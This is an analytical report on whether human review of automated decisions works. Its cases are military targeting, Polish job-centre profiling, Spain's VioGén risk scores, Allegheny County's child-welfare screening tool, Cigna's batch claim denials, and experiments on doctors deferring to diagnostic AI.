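Critics of these systems argue that speed makes human approval a formality. A reviewer who has seconds or minutes can check that an entry is complete, but cannot work out why it is there. The software can also add targets faster than people can clear them, so a slow reviewer appears to be holding everyone up. One of Abraham's sources said that when officers called off an attack they moved straight on, with "another 36,000 waiting". *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes Renic and Schwarz, who wrote that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti there would be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

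Defenders reply that targets are meant to be reviewed before the final click. Armies decide in advance which categories of people and places they may lawfully attack, and analysts build a file on each target. Albergotti's sources said the Minab base was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. People would also have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. A commander who approves a strike then relies on colleagues' work, as commanders must in any large campaign.

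That is a good reply when the earlier review covered the particular target. For Lavender, as the sources describe it, the earlier review was a policy on whom to bomb and a test of several hundred names. The test could show that roughly one name in ten was wrong, but not which ones. Nobody had examined most of the individuals before the 20-second check, so the officer had no earlier decision about them to rely on. Bulk sign-off of insurance denials has the same weakness.

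In Minab, people had probably examined the individual site, but their information was out of date. A lawyer may correctly approve a naval building as a target before it becomes a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Outdated intelligence is hard for an approver to notice because an old file looks much like a new one. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look outside the file. According to Albergotti, an internet search could have revealed the school, but reviewers who saw no comparison of old and new images had little reason to doubt the target.

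The same thing has happened without AI. The New York Times recalls that in 1999 the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site and ordered the strike, which killed three people. People at each stage can treat approval at another stage as the real check. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to asking only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, because the software is one part of a larger system of people, databases and procedures.

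The analyst's 2019 note suggests that earlier review can work, because someone noticed the school. The review failed because the note stayed in a separate tool and the target remained approved by default. If the database had suspended any target that an analyst questioned, the commander could not have approved this one until someone answered the question. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns, and what procedures exist for then reviewing the target.

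## Risk scores with an override button in Poland, Spain and Pennsylvania

Many government offices give officials a formal way to contradict the computer, which the analyst who noticed the Minab school lacked. An official sees a score or category on the screen and can change it before it determines what help or protection someone gets. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) says this kind of human oversight has become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms.

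Officials in three systems that allow overrides used that power very differently. Polish job-centre staff changed about one result in 170, and Spanish police changed about one in 20. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode a third of their tool's strongest recommendations.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the University of Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how software calculated the profile from 24 questions. Eight answers, including age, sex, education and time out of work, came from existing records. A counsellor chose the other sixteen from fixed lists during an interview. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options but omitted homelessness and criminal records,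 which people often mentioned.

Profile I was for people likely to find work easily. Profile II was for those who needed some support, and it gave access to the widest range of help. Profile III was for people the software placed furthest from the labour market. They lost access to most regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones meant for them. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

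The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the people they were interviewing, in case they tried to cheat. Some of those people later told the researchers that they hadn't known they were being profiled or which profile they had. There was also no administrative appeal against the result, so the counsellor was almost the only person who could catch a mistake.

Counsellors had to type a justification to replace the computer's profile with another, but not to accept it. The software recorded each change and displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the counsellor "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The ministry's training handbook suggested changing a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, which is a way to catch dishonest clients rather than a faulty formula.

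The ministry reported in 2015 that counsellors had changed 0.58% of results, and that 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the early rate as just under 1 in 100, and later research put the rate below 4%.

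### Why Polish counsellors seldom said no

Counsellors had very little time. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, published a report that drew on its statistics from 100 labour offices and on interviews with officials and unemployed people. In one short-staffed office, interviews took about seven minutes and staff handled 60 to 70 people a day. Nationally, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to the ministry's data, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

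AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision to override. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to correct the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and attributed this partly to policy and to how the offices were run. This is evidence of pressure from above, but not of an outright ban. In many areas the computer's result in effect settled the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. All the offices used the same software, so the software cannot explain this difference.

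Managers encouraged exceptions that helped their own results. The government rewarded job centres for getting people into work, and staff could share the money as bonuses. One manager told staff to offer motivated people in profile I the extra help normally reserved for profile II, because "we will have higher employment efficiency". Staff had no such incentive to move someone out of profile III, since that person was less likely to find a job.

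Some counsellors influenced the result without openly overriding it. When a homeless person described their situation, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" as the nearest available obstacle. Staff in the same office also made sure that some homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score. The questionnaire eventually circulated online, and according to Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, some unemployed people gave answers that would put them in profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. The official override rate therefore includes only the disagreements that counsellors were willing to record.

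In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. But the scheme ended mainly because Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) ruled in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018) that parliament could not leave the rules for profiling to a ministerial regulation. The court gave the government 12 months to act but upheld the lack of a separate appeal. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. Flaszyńska adds that they kept a revised questionnaire as an optional aid.

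### VioGén and the Spanish police

The Spanish government launched VioGén in 2007 to manage domestic-violence cases and predict further attacks. According to The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), police enter details such as whether the aggressor has made death threats or uses drugs, and the system calculates a risk level.

That level guides how the police protect the woman. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers make occasional, discreet checks on women with the lowest scores and give those with the highest an alarm button. An officer who thinks the danger is greater can raise the score by hand. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, told AlgorithmWatch that the formula was simple and gave more weight to factors that research had linked to repeat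 violence. He declined to disclose the formula, so outsiders cannot tell which facts it might neglect.

Starting in 2018, Eticas, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, repeatedly offered the interior ministry a free and confidential audit. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it. In 2021 Eticas began an audit without the ministry's help, as part of its Adversarial Audit Project (Eticas 2024). It worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports women who have survived domestic violence, and used reverse engineering to work out the system's behavior without access to its code.

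Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the system and only 35% knew their risk score. A woman who doesn't know her score cannot tell the police that it looks too low. The women were reached through a support group, so they may not be typical of everyone the system assesses.

The audit is best known for reporting that police keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded from this that police were leaving the decision to an algorithm. But AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas had no access to the system, so it probably repeated the figure rather than measuring it again. The rate is therefore a poor guide to what Spanish police do now.

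### What deaths after low scores show

Australia's ABC News reported that Eticas found 71 women who were killed by current or former partners after being scored as medium, low or negligible risk. The report gives the period as 2003 to 2021, though VioGén did not exist before 2007. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes one killing after a low score. It reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

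A count of deaths cannot by itself show that the scores are bad. Suppose 95,000 women have low scores and 5,000 have high ones, and partners kill 1 in 10,000 of the first group and 1 in 1,000 of the second. About ten women with low scores and five with high scores would die, even though the system had correctly picked out a group at ten times the risk. Extra protection may also save some of the women with high scores, which would make the low-scoring group look worse by comparison.

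Judging the system requires knowing what happened to women at every risk level and what protection they had. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded Eticas, told ABC that the system's engineers never had data on what happened to women after they received a score. If so, neither the engineers nor the police could learn which low scores an officer should have raised.

### The fault in Allegheny County

Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models estimate each child's chances of being removed from home and of being the subject of another report. The models use county records on demographics, public benefits, criminal justice, behavioural health and earlier contact with child-welfare services.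 The worker sees only the highest score for any child in the family, with no explanation of what produced it.

If a child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

Some time after launch, the county discovered that a fault had made some scores wrong. Database queries had returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. Most were the same or close, but some differed greatly. The study covered 11,802 cases and left out those the law required the county to investigate.

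The researchers first checked whether the workers paid attention to the tool at all. The share of cases the workers sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But they chose different cases. Of those that should have had the "mandatory" label, they sent 58% for investigation before the launch and 71% after.

Workers often caught cases that the tool had scored too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underscored cases for investigation and about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to order an investigation as when the "mandatory" label appeared.

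Later decisions suggest that the workers were right to worry about these families. When a worker orders an investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to provide services. In the same range of scores, families whose score was too low received services after more than half of the visits, compared with 15% for the others. These figures don't show how many children the workers missed, because nobody visited the families whose cases the workers closed.

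The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers overrode the "mandatory" label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases that had it and 43% of those that shouldn't have had it. If a fifth of the labels were wrong (an invented share, for illustration), workers must have overridden about 32% of the correct ones, which is only modestly below 43%. But overriding a correct label wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the county expected workers to consider other things, such as a recent investigation or what the caller had said.

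### What the hotline workers could see

Hotline workers heard the allegation itself, which the score did not include. They could also check the county's data system, which still showed a family's correct history when the tool had counted it as zero. They had time to check, and they had learned to judge cases from the raw records before the tool existed.

The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the tool. A worker who read a family's records and ignored the score on the screen would also have agreed more often with the recalculated score, because it summarised the same records. The study cannot show whether workers spotted the errors or ignored the score, but either way the wrong score did not stop them from using better evidence. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the correct data. Even a score based on correct data could still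 have misstated the child's risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues considered whether a more informative screen would have helped. If it had displayed the inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros. But they might instead have trusted the summary, stopped opening the original records, and missed more.

### What an override rate can prove

The three rates count different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

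| System | Share overridden | Of what | What counts as an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 0.58% | All results | A recorded change to another profile |
| VioGén | About 5% | All scores | A change to the automatic score |
| Allegheny | 34% | Only cases labelled "mandatory" | Closing the case without an investigation |

Polish counsellors would have looked more independent if the ministry had counted only the results that mattered most to people, such as assignments to profile III. The Allegheny rate would have been lower if it had included routine cases where the score and the worker agreed.

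Even if the override rates were comparable, they would not show which overrides were right, since careful and careless review can produce the same rate. The Allegheny study is more informative because the fault produced two scores for each case, one displayed and one recalculated, so the researchers could see whether workers behaved differently when the displayed score was wrong. Poland and Spain published no such comparison.

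Polish counsellors probably accepted many poor results. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the algorithm used unreliable data and that its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had wanted about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 it changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that the change would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed.

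That estimate gives a rough limit on how well the review worked. If each person had one right profile, at least one formula was wrong about each person the old and new formulas classified differently, so at least one must have been wrong for more than 5% of people. If that was the old formula, counsellors caught less than an eighth of its mistakes, because they changed only 0.58% of its results. The calculation can't be used to judge the early override rate if only the new formula was wrong that often. It also leaves out the mistakes that counsellors prevented by adjusting the answers they entered.

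### Information, authority and blame

Differences in what staff knew beyond the data used for the score probably explain much of the contrast. The Allegheny score came from county records, and the workers also had information from the phone call. In Poland, most of the score came from answers the counsellor had just ticked in an interview of about five minutes. A counsellor who disagreed with the result had little other evidence against it, and could go back and change the answers instead of overriding the score. Spanish police also supply the facts used for the score, but an officer who has met the woman may know things the form doesn't cover.

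Allegheny workers overrode the score far more often than Polish counsellors did, even though getting a supervisor's approval looks harder than typing a justification. The number of steps therefore cannot by itself explain the contrast. In Allegheny, the supervisor shared in the decision by agreeing to it in advance, while Polish counsellors made the change alone and had to worry about what a supervisor or the ministry might say later. The county also presented its score as one consideration among several, whereas the Polish ministry had promoted profiling as an objective replacement for its staff's subjective judgement.

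Fear of blame can influence officials even when they have full authority to override a system. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), operators may leave a result alone because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to have been right. A Polish counsellor who accepted a wrong profile ran little risk, because the person affected might never learn of it and could not appeal. On the Allegheny hotline, closing a case might leave a child in danger, so workers had a strong reason to investigate when a low score looked wrong. This could be why they corrected low scores more clearly than high ones, although the study did not test this explanation.

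*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four influences on how Polish staff oversaw the algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The three systems differ in all four, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. The differences between Polish offices are better evidence that local organisation matters, because the offices had the same software and national rules, although their clients and workloads differed.

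The Allegheny result may not last, because the workers had learned the job before they had a score to rely on. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators. The study's data end in December 2017, 17 months after the launch, when many of the staff had worked without the tool.

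## Bulk sign-off of insurance denials at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, could refuse payment for dozens of patients at once, whereas the officials in Poland, Spain and Pennsylvania considered one score at a time. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reconstructs the procedure from company documents and interviews with former employees. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published the investigation in March 2023 with another outlet, The Capitol Forum.

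### How the PxDx system worked

American insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Typically, a nurse screens the claim, and then the decision goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. Former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process this way, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims.

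Cigna recruited Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, in 2010 to find savings. His team listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for particular tests and treatments. Software compared the codes on each bill with the list, which the company called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". The software paid the claim if the codes matched and sent it to a medical director for denial if they did not.

Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Muney agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

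### What an average of 1.2 seconds means

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A company spreadsheet listed how many claims individual doctors denied in January and February. The table shows how long those denials would have taken at 1.2 seconds each and at four minutes each, the time Cigna's records listed for a prior authorisation (a decision made before treatment on whether to cover it).

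| Medical director | Denials in two months | Hours at 1.2 seconds each | Hours at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheryl Dopke | 121,000 | 40 | 8,067 |
| Richard Capek | More than 80,000 | 27 | 5,333 |
| Paul Rossi | More than 63,000 | 21 | 4,200 |
| All doctors | More than 300,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

Dopke could not have spent four minutes on each claim, because that would have taken about 25 doctors working full time for two months, or about 320 hours each.

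ProPublica did not explain how the average of 1.2 seconds per claim was calculated or publish the total time. The figure may have come from a column in Cigna's spreadsheets called "handle time". Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Cigna described handle time as the average time its doctors took for each type of task, while former Cigna doctors understood it as the most time they were supposed to take. If the 1.2 seconds came from that column, it could have been a target rather than a measurement.

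The original article also had a running counter of how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader was on the page. In a copy on the North Dakota legislature's website, it had reached 6,618 after 91 minutes and 55 seconds. This is 1.2 claims a second rather than one claim every 1.2 seconds, so whoever programmed the counter probably inverted the figure.

Even if the average is correct, we can't tell from it how long a doctor spent on a particular claim. A doctor who takes a minute over a batch of 50 averages 1.2 seconds a claim, whether the doctor glances at all 50 or studies one and ignores the rest. But the total time limits how many claims doctors could have examined properly. If 300,000 denials took 100 hours, at most 1,500 of them, or one in 200, could have received four minutes of review each.

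### Cigna's reply

Cigna Healthcare, the company's health-benefits business, wrote in a rebuttal on its website that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. It said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. It also said that the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all the company's claims. In a press release that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described the software as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm".

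Cigna's percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If those denials were the 6% of claims that the software didn't pay, it checked about five million claims in that period and paid 4.7 million. But the 94% that it paid never reached a doctor, so that figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors reviewed the rest.

Cigna was probably right that PxDx was not AI, since both sides describe software that looked up pairs of codes in a list. But a fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again rejected the word "algorithm" but admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

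The claim that PxDx was meant to speed up payment does not fit at least one test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the PxDx list a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. A company presentation described the existing practice as "Pay for all conditions without review", so there was no review for the software to speed up. Cigna added the test, expecting to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million.

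The main dispute is over what the doctors looked at. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. They said medical directors approved a denial only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Former employees had said doctors did not open patients' files, which the lawyers' account does not contradict.

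According to the lawyers, the doctors had little information that the software lacked. They could confirm that two codes did not match. More time with the same screen would not have helped much, because they would have needed the medical record to discover that the patient's own doctor had entered the wrong code or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test.

### Why individual review did not pay

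The nerve test figures work out to a saving of about $135 per denied claim. The denials saved money because doctors spent almost no time on them. If an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, refusing these claims one at a time would have cost Cigna more than paying them.

Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. At four minutes a claim, the 300,000 denials would have kept about 60 doctors busy full time for the two months. Cigna sent its monthly spreadsheet to just over 70 doctors. Muney believed that PxDx had saved billions of dollars and improved the company's profits, but Cigna says the savings went to its clients, such as employers. Careful individual review would have used up much of the savings.

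### Appeals and reversals

Patients and their doctors could appeal, but Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5% of people would do so after a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, appeals would correct only 15,000 of 300,000 denials. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said insurers know that many patients will grumble about a bill of this size but pay it. Cigna points out that doctors can also resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code, so some corrections would not show up as appeals. It also says that doctors in its network should not bill patients for these denials.

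Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain, was one patient who did appeal. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna sent a letter signed by Dopke refusing to pay the $350 bill for the test. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The case shows that PxDx could produce a wrong denial and that an internal appeal could fail to correct it, but not how often either happened.

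A higher reversal rate has been reported for denials of prior authorisation, a different kind of decision. In May 2023, ProPublica reported on a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. She wrote that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the government's insurance programme for older and disabled people) appealed about one in five of these denials, and that about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80% cannot be applied to denials that nobody challenged. The committee asked Cigna for the equivalent figures on PxDx, but none appear to be public.

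### One click for fifty claims

A doctor who signs 50 denials with one click decides only whether to submit the batch, whereas a Polish counsellor who doubted a profile had one person's result on the screen. To question a single claim, the doctor must first pick it out, and a list of mismatched codes gives little reason to choose one over another. Denying another claim in the batch takes no extra effort, while investigating it means finding and reading its file.

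Automation bias therefore explains little here. A doctor who distrusted the software completely would still have seen two codes that did not match. Approval fatigue does not fit well either, because one answer covered many claims. By the standard Jovchevski and colleagues propose, the fault lies with those who arranged the work, because the doctors had no practical way to reach the evidence against a wrong denial. Two former doctors told ProPublica they considered the system unfair to patients. A former executive who helped conceive it said his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

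Cigna also tracked its doctors' speed, even on cases they reviewed one at a time. Debby Day, a medical director there until 2022, checked denials that nurses had recommended, and she found serious mistakes by reading the files. One nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had an injured hip and needed a hip scan. In another case, Cigna had refused a test as unnecessary for a sexually transmitted disease, but the patient had toenail fungus.

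Day worked more slowly than most of her colleagues, and Cigna warned that it might fire her unless she raised her score on the monthly spreadsheet to 70%. Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed:

score = (cases of each type × handle time for that type, added together) ÷ hours worked

Under this formula, a doctor who took twice the listed time on every case would score 50%, whether or not the decisions were right. If the formula also covered PxDx claims at 1.2 seconds each, a doctor who spent a minute on one file would have been credited with only 1.2 seconds. Day said she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell her. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and said it forbids rubber-stamping. It also said the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate and their formula might be too.

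Batch approval can be defended where a rule settles every claim. Cigna says it based its coverage policies on current medical research, so experts had in a sense made the decision in advance. Medicare also denies some claims automatically, although Cigna and ProPublica disagree about whether it does so on medical grounds. But if a rule settles the claims, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and patients whose plans entitle them to a doctor's decision do not get one.

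### The lawsuits

That promise is central to a lawsuit that Cigna members filed in California in July 2023. The main ruling is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, Judge Dale Drozd had to assume the members' allegations were true. The members said their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors had done so by using PxDx. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the members alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

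Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six members could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system never handled their claims, and they had no evidence that it did. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another member dropped out in August 2026, leaving two.

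By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the members to file their request to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit began in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). But the parties in the two cases were still coordinating their questioning of witnesses in August 2026.

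### State laws on who must decide

California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request as medically unnecessary. Cigna could argue that it had complied because a doctor signed the denials. Newer state laws also specify what the review must involve.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the law also covers other software tools, Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" matters much less. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, medical history, information that a pair of billing codes does not supply.

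Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, targets batch approval more directly. It requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, bars the companies and staff who review claims from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.

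None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even if an insurer such as Cigna runs the plan. The federal Department of Labor oversees those plans, and in April 2024 it was still examining bulk denials.

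## Doctors given wrong advice by diagnostic AI

Doctors who use diagnostic AI can normally check its answer against the scan, slide or recording, whereas Cigna's medical directors had little more than billing codes to go on. In several experiments, doctors using diagnostic AI still accepted many wrong answers. But in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers than radiologists without it.

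### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system that the researchers had made up. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's screen showed a suggested category and a heatmap. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

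| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the two accuracy figures by the test's mix of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Copying every suggestion from the fake AI would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced radiologists did about as well as that. The others corrected at most a quarter of its mistakes and gave a wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where it was right.

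Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have scored without one. Correct suggestions may have raised the 80% figures, in which case the drop to 20% overstates the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. But the high error rate could have biased the result in either direction. The radiologists had more chances to notice that the system was unreliable than they would have had with one that was wrong once in 50 cases.

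In a small British study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, and the readers made them on images they could often read correctly by themselves. The researchers deliberately filled the test with AI mistakes, so the study shows how readers responded to a missing prompt but not how often that would happen in a clinic.

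### Pathologists who moved towards the AI's estimate

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI system instead of a simulated one. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. For one common method, direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

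The experts first estimated 20 images without the AI. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with the AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when experts had no time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one. But in 38 of the assisted estimates (7%), which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. These harmful switches outnumbered the helpful ones.

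The average error can fall even while more experts' estimates cross the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose one image has 40% tumour cells, and the AI moves an expert's estimate from 60% to 45%. Another has 23%, and the AI moves the estimate from 22% to 27%. The average error falls from 10.5 points to 4.5, but only the second estimate crosses the threshold, and it does so in the wrong direction.

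The 7% figure is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong. Experts who started with a correct answer must have switched more than 7% of the time when the AI gave an incorrect one.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists vary a good deal on this task, and no group repeated it without assistance, so the AI's influence cannot be separated from ordinary inconsistency. Everyone also used the AI in the second round, when practice may have helped them. A statistical model of the final estimates gives better evidence of the AI's influence. It put a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's figure, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 under time pressure.

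Giving the AI nearly equal weight can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and about equally accurate estimates is usually better than either. However, the experts could only partly tell good AI figures from bad ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that bad figures shifted the experts' estimates, though less than good ones did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### A heart-sound system that got steadily worse

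A system that has been reliable can also break down, and the doctor's trust is then based on how it used to perform. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that simulated this. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal after learning that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth.

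Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which had reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so participants answered correctly whenever they rejected its advice. They therefore caught 58% of its errors. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, which was right nine times out of ten. They must have rejected between 10% of its correct recommendations, if they never caught its single mistake, and 21%, if they always did.

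In the later blocks, the participants did better than the AI but worse than doctors working alone. The researchers could make the second comparison because one group recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of those answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks. Participants in that group had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it afterwards, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. In the last block, the researchers had even paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording as an extra clue. Schlicker and colleagues report that participants received no feedback on their answers, so they could notice the decline only by disagreeing with the AI more often. Someone who disagrees with a system advertised as 96% accurate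 may well blame their own hearing. Participants' confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which the researchers tentatively suggest is why they deferred to it.

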